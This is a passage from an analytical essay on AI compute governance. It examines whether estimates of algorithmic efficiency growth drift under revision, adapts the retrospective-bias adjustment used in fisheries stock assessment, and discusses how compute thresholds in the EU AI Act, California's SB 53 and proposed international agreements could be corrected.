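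Other writers treat these figures as estimates of one quantity. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the sixfold gain as "even higher" than earlier findings. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a single range of 3 to 60 times a year. If a model takes 10^25 FLOP today, matching its performance three years from now would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP at the lower rate and 5 × 10^19 at the higher one.

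*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also finds that sources disagree about the rate of efficiency growth by an order of magnitude. It models whether AI research could speed itself up without more compute or more researchers. Knowing the rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, more than knowing all the other inputs.

### Three reasons for a higher figure

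A new efficiency estimate can be higher than an old one because progress has sped up, because the two studies measure different things, or because researchers have revised the figure for the same years. Only repeated revisions to the figure for the same years make a retrospective pattern. If a fish stock grows from 100 to 120 tonnes between two assessments, the higher estimate is not a revision, nor is a difference that arises because one assessment counted cod and the next counted haddock.

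If old efficiency estimates were right for their own years but progress has since sped up, a regulator needs newer data. But if researchers keep raising their estimates for the same past years, the newest estimate is probably too low as well, and the regulator has reason to adjust it upward.

### Different quantities under similar names

Much of the rise in the table coincides with a change in what researchers measured. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, heavily revised in February 2026, Steven Byrnes argues that three similar figures describe different things, although they look like independent confirmation of one another. The figures are the 8-month halving time, the threefold yearly gain in *The Price of Progress* (a halving time of about 7½ months), and a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a fourfold yearly gain (6 months).

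*The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running a model of a given quality, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Byrnes thinks this cost has fallen mainly because developers distil their best models into small ones. The 8-month figure is for training, and Byrnes attributes most of that progress to a few innovations that became more valuable as models grew.

Amodei's guess would imply a gain of about 16,000 times over seven years. Byrnes finds this hard to believe and suspects that it includes some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them reduce the share of their rated speed that it uses from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. If the company calls this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, it has counted the same improvement twice. Byrnes describes the essay as quick work by a non-expert,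 so its numbers are rough, but the distinctions do not depend on them.

One of Byrnes's examples shows how much the estimated rate of progress depends on what counts as efficiency. nanochat, a recent open-source project, matches GPT-2 at about a 600th of the original training cost, seven years later. Byrnes suggests that this reduction could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the hardware and 8 from better data. On that breakdown, the annual gain is 2.5 times with everything included, 1.9 times without the cheaper hardware and 1.3 times from learning algorithms alone. A series of studies that each used a broader definition would therefore report faster progress each time, even if they all compared the same two models.

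Efficiency estimates based on prices can be even higher. The cost of running a model that matches GPT-3.5 on a standard knowledge test fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, or about 17-fold a year. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* cites this alongside the 16-month doubling in image classification but warns that the two are not directly comparable.

### The MIRI estimate and its critics

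Scher's figure for MIRI measures only catch-up efficiency. It combines compute estimates from Epoch AI with scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. At five-point intervals on the index, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The 12 lines gave yearly gains from 2 to 30,000 times. The median gain is 16 times, and an average using weights that Scher chose by judgment is nearly 60 times.

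A critic objected that the result was mostly due to two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which many people believe needed huge amounts of compute because their methods were inefficient. If an inefficient model is the first to reach a score, an ordinary model that later matches it with less compute looks like a great advance. The critic wanted separate estimates for catching up with inefficient models and with efficient ones.

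Scher removed Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 and repeated the calculation. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. Llama 3.1 405B had little influence. Grok 3 had more, since removing it lowered one of the lines from about 30,000 times a year to about 3,000. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong but still considered the method unreliable because its results varied so widely.

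Other objections also suggest the figure is too high. Developers may increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, and test questions may leak into training data. Reasoning models use more compute when they answer, which training compute figures don't include. Missing data could also exaggerate the gain. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute, but Scher had no good compute estimate for it, so the line starts from Grok 3.

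Despite this dispute, the two made similar forecasts. The critic expected the least compute needed for one high score to fall from 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to about 3 × 10^23 in the year to September 2026, a factor of about 13, and Scher thought that quite likely. Overall, Scher expected a gain of 20 times in the coming year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, according to MIRI.

Even if the MIRI figure is right, it does not revise the 8-month halving time, because the older estimate covers pre-training up to 2023, while MIRI's covers both pre-training and post-training from 2023 to 2025. The closest comparison for MIRI's figure is the median of about 10 times a year that Ho and colleagues found in their capability bands. Both of these catch-up estimates date from late 2025, so they can't show how such estimates change with hindsight.

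### Whether progress has sped up

Ho and colleagues tested whether the pace of progress changed in the language-model data. They let the halving time differ before and after a cutoff year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017. They did not consider this strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, though their method could have missed a smaller one.

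A stronger hint comes from the benchmark scale, on which Ho and colleagues found that growth in the capability of leading models rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. This 1.95-fold increase was just short of the twofold threshold they had set for detecting an acceleration. When they tested the procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Capability also grows when developers use more compute, so faster capability growth doesn't necessarily mean faster efficiency growth.

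Some of the increase in published rates may therefore be real, in which case the older estimates were not wrong about their own years.

### New estimates for the same years

The clearest upward change is in computer vision, where the estimated halving time fell from 16 months in Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study to 9 months in Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 study. Over seven years, a 9-month halving time implies about a 650-fold gain, compared with the 44-fold gain in the earlier study. But the methods differ. Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to match one old model, while Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to many results. The later estimate is also imprecise. Tadepalli gives its interval as 4 to 25 months, which includes the earlier figure.

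For language models, the later estimates are lower. Ho and colleagues estimated an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues first estimated 2.2 times a year for 2012 to 2023 from their experiments, then revised this to 2.1. Part of the gap between the two groups' estimates may not be a revision, because the experiments leave out some innovations.

Forethought's halving times are about 7 months for leading models and 13 months for models held at 10^18 FLOP. These suggest that the 8-month estimate was nearly right for leading models and too fast for small ones. But both figures depend on the dates chosen. Forethought spreads the gains over 2017 to 2025, but they are measured against an LSTM design that developers could have used in 2012. Spreading the gain for leading models over 2012 to 2025 gives a halving time of nearly 11 months. Gundlach spreads the gain for small models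 over 2012 to 2023, which makes their halving time about 18 months.

Estimates for individual innovations have changed far more than the estimate for the total. Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from the Transformer at about 7-fold (interval 3 to 46). In the revised experiments, it is 352-fold at the compute of leading models in 2023. An estimate of total progress can therefore fall even when the estimate for its largest part rises fiftyfold.

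Another criticism of the 2024 study is that its formula assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given date. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute developers need for the same capability differs by a factor of up to 61. At an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year, that gap equals about four years of progress, so the choice of developers in the data could change the measured trend. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that the resulting bias could go in either direction, and that true growth could be as much as nine times slower than the study found.

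In only two of the changes did the same researchers estimate the same quantity twice, and those two go in opposite directions. Between the two versions of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues lowered their estimate of the total gain for 2012 to 2023 from a factor of 6,930 to about 3,360. Almost all of the reduction was in the gain from scale-dependent innovations, which is extrapolated from small experiments to large models and fell from about 2,700 to 1,300. The gain from everything else stayed at about 2.6.

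In an earlier version of the essay, Byrnes estimated that better learning algorithms, excluding the Transformer and the corrected balance between model size and data, had produced a gain of 3 to 5 times since 2018. Byrnes raised the estimate to about 10 times after readers pointed out missing innovations. Estimates built from a list tend to rise in this way because readers are more likely to notice an omission than to question an item already there.

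For small models between 2019 and 2023, experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply a total efficiency gain of 2.85 times. Gundlach later obtained 6.77 times for the same period from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model the size of GPT-2 to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible. Gundlach suspects that some winning tricks work only at that size or only in the contest, but also that the experiments missed some innovations. The 6.77 figure applies the average rate for 2019 to 2026 to four of those years, so it would be too high if progress was slower before the contest began in 2024.

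| Subject and years | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Change in efficiency growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, from 2012 | Halving every 16 months | Halving every 9 months | Up |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× a year | 2.2× a year | Down |
| Listed innovations in language models, 2012–2023 | 6,930× in total | 3,360× in total | Down |
| Small language models, 2019–2023 | 2.85× in total | 6.77× in total | Up |
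| Learning algorithms beyond the Transformer, since 2018 | 3–5× in total | 10× in total | Up |

Three of the five changes are upward and two are downward. Five coin tosses always produce at least three results on the same side, so this split is no evidence of a drift. Four of the comparisons also use the work of Gundlach and colleagues, so the five are not independent. Even five independent changes would all be upward by chance one time in 32. By contrast, in fisheries, Edgar and colleagues could compare 756 older assessments with newer ones for the same stocks.

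These few comparisons show that an estimate can change a great deal within a year or two, but a regulator cannot derive a correction factor from them, or even tell whether to correct estimates upward or downward.

### Two series with recorded revisions

Two measures of AI capability have a better record of successive editions, though neither measures efficiency. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues to data that Epoch keeps updating. Scores differ slightly between editions, with OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 in one and 142.7 in a later one. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on 16 September 2026, while another Epoch page from that month gives 167. The best score on the index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so the change for o1 equals about ten days of progress.

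METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes a time horizon for each model, which is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes a fix to METR's calculations that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20% and those for older models by less. In the formula for Mohn's rho, a 20% cut is a relative difference of +0.25, because the earlier value was 1.25 times the later one.

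The effect on the growth rate is much smaller. In January 2026 METR had estimated that time horizons had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. If the fix had lowered the newest values by the full 20% and left values from two years earlier unchanged, the doubling time would rise to about 93 days.

The newest values in METR's series changed most, as in fish stock assessments, but a single fix is not enough to establish a pattern. These revisions also don't show which way efficiency estimates might drift, since a model can do better on either measure because its developer used more compute.

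### How to peel an efficiency estimate

Researchers could test for a retrospective pattern directly by peeling one of these estimates. Peeling keeps the method the same, so a change of definition could not affect the result. Ho and colleagues published the code and data for their language-model study. The code for the benchmark scale is also public, and they report that fitting the scale usually takes a few seconds at most.

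The two analyses already described come close to testing whether estimates have been revised in one direction. One splits the language-model data at a cutoff year to test whether the pace changed, and the other extends the benchmark trend from September 2024 to test a forecast. Neither compares two estimates for the same past date, which a test for revision requires.

The language-model formula makes this difficult because it assumes the same growth rate in every year. Suppose efficiency doubled every year until 2019 and has quadrupled every year since, and a researcher fits a single rate to one observation per year from 2012 onwards.

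| Data up to | Fitted gain a year | True gain a year, 2012–2019 | True gain in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.0× | 2× | 2× |
| 2021 | 2.2× | 2× | 4× |
| 2023 | 2.5× | 2× | 4× |

The fitted rate applies to all years, so the estimate for 2012 to 2019 rises as data arrive, although the true rate for those years was 2 throughout. Later estimates are therefore less accurate for the early years, and they are still too low for the latest year. The growth rate here has the same role as natural mortality in a stock assessment. Treating 2023 as the full model and the other two rows as peels gives a rho of −0.15. A regulator could infer from the negative sign that the current estimate is probably too low, but the size of rho would greatly understate the error.

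Another obstacle is that the language-model study has few results from before 2017. When Ho and colleagues left out all the Transformers, which roughly halved the data, the 95% interval for the halving time ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so they could not tell whether efficiency had improved. A peel that removed several years might be just as uninformative. Ho and colleagues also used the full data to choose their preferred formula from about 90 candidates. A fair test would repeat that choice for each peel, because a researcher working in 2020 might have picked a different formula.

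The benchmark scale must be anchored before its peels can be compared, because the same data fit equally well if all capabilities and difficulties move up together. Ho and colleagues anchor it by fixing the difficulty and slope of one benchmark. But they probably still overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, which few models do well on. Models that succeed on those benchmarks could then look too capable at first, and later results would lower their estimated capability, producing a downward revision concentrated in the latest year.

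The figures Ho and colleagues published allow a rough version of one peel. Their estimate relies on three generations of Llama models, the last of which, Llama 3.1, came out in July 2024. Averaging the results for the first two gives a gain of about 4.4 times a year, compared with about 6 for all three. Adding Llama 3.1 therefore raised the estimate by about a third. This peel is rough because it removes only the Llama 3.1 models and keeps all other data from after July 2024. Ho and colleagues also have doubts about the Llama 3.1 result.

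Removing models by release date would not work for catch-up estimates based on the least compute known to reach a score. A model released in 2025 cannot change the minimum for 2023, so the peels would all give the same minimum for that year. Revisions come from overlooked models, so researchers would also need the date on which each score or compute figure became available.

Even if peeling worked, it would produce few comparisons. The first Llama models appeared in 2023, so the benchmark method allows about two yearly peels, compared with the five that ICES uses. Researchers could get more peels by removing a few months of data at a time, but those peels would be even less independent of one another.

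## Correcting a compute threshold for biased efficiency estimates

A regulator can correct a compute threshold only if a law or treaty lets someone change the threshold. Most existing texts allow this, though they differ in who can change the number and how quickly.

### What existing rules say about changing a threshold

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows that the EU's presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP was still in place on 27 July 2026. The Commission must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The article mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons, but sets no timetable and no method for measuring either.

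The phrase "state of the art" also does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. An outdated threshold does less damage in the EU than it would elsewhere, because the Commission can classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review, the most demanding duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend to the Legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update the definitions, but the department cannot change the threshold on its own.

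Earlier California bills gave officials more power. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. SB 53 at first let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but amendments replaced this power with the yearly recommendations, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

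In its recommendations, the department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training starts that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favour a simple, stable threshold, which is somewhat of a reason not to correct it often.

Proposed international agreements address falling compute requirements more directly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a treaty that would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21 FLOP. According to the treaty's summary, both thresholds will need to come down as algorithms improve. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the ban's threshold, and an international agency would later take over the adjustments.

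*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring those above 10^22. The head of the agreement's technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either country could veto the change.

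None of these provisions requires anyone to compare past efficiency estimates with later ones. A regulator could comply with all of them and still lower the threshold by too little every year, with no routine way of finding out.

### How an error in the rate grows

If every biomass estimate is 25% too high, every catch limit set as a fixed share of the estimate is also 25% too high. The percentage error does not grow from year to year.

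An error in a growth rate compounds. A halving time of 8 months means that efficiency grows by a factor of 2.83 a year. A regulator who starts at 10^25 FLOP and lowers the threshold at that rate reaches 4.4 × 10^23 after three years. If the true halving time is 5 months, the threshold should be 6.8 × 10^22, so it is about 6.5 times too loose. If the true halving time is 14 months, the threshold should be 1.7 × 10^24, so it is nearly 4 times too strict.

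| Years since the start | Catch limit, biomass always 25% too high | Threshold, true halving time 5 months | Threshold, true halving time 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 times too high | 1.9 times too loose | 1.6 times too strict |
| 3 | 1.25 times too high | 6.5 times too loose | 3.8 times too strict |
| 5 | 1.25 times too high | 23 times too loose | 9 times too strict |

A fixed safety margin is therefore temporary. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP partly to leave a buffer against algorithmic progress. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art at the time, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency triples every year, a model trained at the limit would match DeepSeek-V3 after one year. Scher and colleagues imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after they wrote it, so the buffer could be gone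 before enforcement begins. At the 16-fold yearly gain from MIRI's catch-up study, it would last less than five months.

### Applying the rho adjustment to a growth rate

The rho adjustment divides a biomass estimate by 1 + ρ. For efficiency, the regulator should divide the logarithm of the growth factor, which is the same as using this formula:

adjusted growth factor = (growth factor)^(1 / (1 + ρ))

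Dividing the growth factor itself by 1 + rho would give an answer that depends on the unit of time. With a rho of −0.2, the yearly factor of 2.83 becomes 2.83 / 0.8 = 3.54. But 2.83 a year equals about 1.09 a month, and 1.09 / 0.8 is 1.36 a month, which compounds to about 41 a year. Dividing the logarithm of the growth factor gives the same answer for either unit.

Suppose that a regulator has peeled its efficiency estimate and found an invented rho of −0.2 for the logarithmic growth rate. Earlier estimates were then on average a fifth below the latest estimate for the same period, as they would be if early data gave a halving time of 10 months and later data gave 8. A halving time of 8 months corresponds to a growth factor of 2.83 a year, which has a natural logarithm of 1.04. Dividing 1.04 by 1 + rho, or 0.8, gives a corrected rate of 1.30, which corresponds to a growth factor of about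 3.67 a year and a halving time of 6.4 months.

At the adjusted rate, efficiency improves 49-fold over three years, compared with 23-fold at the unadjusted rate. This lowers the three-year threshold from 4.4 × 10^23 to 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP, a factor of about 2.2. After six years, the adjusted threshold would be 4.8 times lower than the unadjusted one, because the error and the correction both compound. A rho of +0.2 would instead raise the three-year threshold by a factor of about 1.7.

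### Why no particular rho is justified yet

The few revisions on record go in both directions. In two cases the same researchers estimated the same quantity twice, and the relative differences on the logarithmic scale are about +0.09 for Gundlach and colleagues and −0.4 for Byrnes. Using the first as rho would raise the three-year threshold by a factor of 1.3, and using the second would lower it by a factor of 8. A regulator could defend either result by choosing which revision to use.

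Forecasts are just as uncertain. MIRI's forecast of a 20-fold gain in one year has an 80% interval of 2 to 200. In the units of rho, that forecast would be too high by 3.3 if the true gain were 2 and too low by 0.43 if it were 200. These are possible forecast errors, not revisions to past values, but they show that a correction of −0.2 is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

A threshold may also change the rate of efficiency progress it is meant to follow. Because many past gains depended on scale, progress could slow if a cap stops training runs from growing. If Forethought's 13-month halving time for fixed compute applied under a cap, a threshold lowered at the 8-month rate would be too low by a factor of 3.3 after three years. Forethought concludes that a hard cap may hold up better than earlier work suggested, and that the case for also banning algorithmic research is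 therefore weaker.

But Forethought also thinks that scale dependence makes the past a poorer guide to the future. Each increase in compute may add worthwhile methods that nobody could have recognised in smaller experiments. That would matter most under a plan that keeps raising the limit, such as the AI 2040 proposal to let training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress.

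Automated research could make efficiency grow faster than it has in the past. In Tadepalli's model, AI research sped itself up in 49% of simulated runs. This happened in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. During such an acceleration, a rho calculated from earlier years would understate the error, as it does for a fish stock whose retrospective pattern is getting worse.

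### What a regulator could borrow now

The easiest practice to copy from stock assessment is keeping vintages, the successive published versions of an estimate. A regulator that relies on an efficiency estimate can archive each version with its publication date, data, code and definitions. California's yearly report would be a natural place to do this, although the law does not require the report to include an efficiency estimate. If the department included one every year, starting with the report due by 1 January 2027, it would have six vintages and five year-to-year comparisons by 2032.

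The next step is a retrospective test on a date fixed in advance. The regulator would rerun its current method with the most recent years of data successively removed, and would also compare the estimates it actually used at different times. Fixing the date guards against the selective rechecking that Satterthwaite simulated. If officials reopen an estimate only when doing so would tighten the threshold, or only when developers complain that the threshold is too strict, they can introduce a bias that the original estimates did not have.

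Fisheries agencies have also shown the value of deciding beforehand what result will lead to a correction. The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission's decision tree does this with bounds on rho and a confidence interval. An adjusted value can be outside the interval from one method and inside the interval from another, so the commission tells assessors to use the interval on which they base their catch forecasts and judgments of stock status.

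A compute regulator would face the same choice. Ho and colleagues' preferred halving time has an interval of 5 to 14 months, and the interval across their ten best models is 1.5 to 17.6 months. The adjusted halving time of 6.4 months falls within both, so the invented rho of −0.2 would not count as a major pattern under the commission's rule. The commission's numerical bounds on rho should not be applied to compute, because they come from simulated fish populations.

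The trigger for a correction has to balance false alarms against delay. If revisions were independent and equally likely to go either way, five in a row towards faster growth would happen by chance only once in 32 times. But with one revision a year, a regulator would wait five years to see them, and by then a threshold that assumed efficiency doubles every 8 months instead of every 5 would be 23 times too loose. Three in a row would take three years and happen by chance one time in eight. A sensible rule might order a closer investigation after three in a row and require stronger evidence for an automatic correction.

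The practice of watching for bias in the dangerous direction also applies to compute thresholds. For efficiency growth, that direction is a negative rho, and a regulator could investigate estimates that show one first.

A regulator should also reset the level of the threshold, because correcting the rate alone leaves past errors in place. Suppose that after three years it learns that the halving time was 5 months all along. If it applies the new rate only from then on, the threshold falls from 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP to 8.4 × 10^22 over the fourth year. Recalculating from the original 10^25 gives 1.3 × 10^22. Without a reset, the threshold is therefore still 6.5 times too high, and it will stay 6.5 times too high until the regulator resets it.

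Testing actual models could be a better way to reset the threshold than recalculating it. If the regulator knows what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could do when the threshold was set, it can look for the least compute that now produces the same capability. This measures the current compute requirement directly, so errors in the yearly rates no longer matter. It would require more models with reliable compute figures than researchers have had so far.

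A large reset could catch developers in the middle of a training run. Regulators could soften this by announcing the new threshold in advance and applying it only to runs that start later, though that leaves the old threshold in place for longer.

Retrospective tests cannot determine the starting level of a threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four specify thresholds, and the level above which they would prohibit training ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. That thousandfold difference is as large as the efficiency gain from more than six and a half years of doubling every 8 months. It mostly reflects disagreement about what is dangerous and what governments would accept, which better estimates of efficiency growth would not resolve.

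### Where the comparison with fisheries breaks down

Fisheries scientists have yearly research surveys that do not depend on the fleet. Nothing comparable exists for algorithmic efficiency, which researchers have to infer largely from models that companies chose to train.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would create something closer to a survey. Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit the code, the data and a compute estimate, and inspectors could ask for copies of the model during and after training. Scher and colleagues expect this to keep the technical body somewhat up to date on algorithmic progress. But monitored runs could use only techniques on an approved list, so a developer with a forbidden improvement would avoid using it there, and the survey could miss the methods that matter most.

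Definitions are also less stable for compute than for spawning stock biomass, which means much the same thing from one assessment to the next. Even the definition of a FLOP can vary between treaties. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while Scher and colleagues count either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or all operations in the format used, whichever is higher. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports disagreement about whether a threshold should include the compute used for post-training or for running the model. A regulator would have to measure efficiency with the same definition as its threshold, and start a new series of vintages whenever the definition changed.

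Some improvements require almost no training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists longer reasoning, distillation, and fine-tuning, the last of which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. It also cites Sara Hooker's argument that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, Scher's team accepts several of these limits but still prefers compute because a regulator can measure it before a dangerous model exists.

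Developers may also have a reason to hide efficiency gains, just as fleets have a reason to under-report their catch. If the threshold follows a published efficiency estimate, each method a company discloses helps lower its own future limit. The correction could then make the data it depends on less complete, and peeling would not reveal this because the missing data would be absent from every peel. Audits could help, as could the whistleblower protections in both draft treaties.

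The consequences of a mistake are harder to reverse than in most fisheries. Managers who discover that a limit was too high can close the fishery, and the stock may recover. A company can withdraw access to a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model once its weights (the numbers that define it) are public. *The Closing Window* estimates that the weights of the largest open models take up about 1 terabyte, which is easy to copy. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, but running it takes only a few. Even if a developer deleted an unreleased model, other countries might have no way to confirm that every copy was gone.

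A compute threshold also has a practical minimum, unlike a catch limit, which inspectors can enforce even at zero by checking whether boats leave port. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, anyone could own up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors without monitoring. Such a cluster would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only about a week to reach 10^22. If the threshold started at 10^24 and halved every 8 months, it would fall to 10^22 in about four and a half years. With the 6.4-month halving time from the invented rho adjustment, it would take about three and a half years. A threshold below 10^22 would be very hard to enforce, regardless of the efficiency estimates.

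### Correcting only towards strictness

Because a released model cannot be recalled, it may seem safest to accept only revisions that tighten the threshold. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti argues that developers should have to produce evidence that a system is safe before building it, as companies do in other high-risk industries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute team argues for low thresholds as a precaution, because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model.

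These are good arguments for a cautious threshold, but accepting revisions in only one direction is a poor way to get one. Suppose that efficiency grows 2.83 times a year, and that each year's estimate is equally likely to be 2.3 or 3.5. A regulator who follows every estimate will be right on average. One who accepts the high estimates but keeps 2.83 whenever the estimate is lower will typically have a threshold 2.8 times too strict after ten years. The excess strictness comes entirely from random error, and it would keep growing even if the danger did not.

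The burden would fall increasingly on small developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. In the worked example, the invented correction extends the rules to models trained with between 2.0 × 10^23 and 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost roughly $200,000 to $440,000 at the same price. Some university groups and small companies could afford that, and many would be training models for narrow purposes that pose little risk. They also have fewer lawyers and engineers to deal with a regulator than large companies do. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a very strict agreement, acknowledge that it would forgo some benefits, and their draft allows exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

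Regulators can be cautious without biasing the estimate. Fisheries managers treat the rho adjustment and the buffer for uncertainty as separate steps. A compute regulator could likewise make its best estimate first, then add a safety margin and publish its size. It could, for example, base the threshold on a halving time of 5 months, the fast end of the published interval, instead of 8. After three years this gives 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about 6.5 times stricter than the central estimate, and critics can see how much the margin lowers the threshold. If the regulator also applied an unproven rho of −0.2, it would allow for the same concern twice, cutting the halving time to 4 months and the threshold to 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP, about 23 times below the central estimate.

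The reasonable margin depends on what happens to a developer who crosses the threshold. If the developer must file a report or undergo an evaluation, a threshold half as high as it should be creates some extra paperwork and staff work, but the regulator learns about models it would otherwise have missed. If the developer must stop, the same error blocks harmless projects. A regulator with two thresholds, like those in the draft treaties, could therefore put a generous margin on the lower one and require stronger evidence before tightening the upper one.
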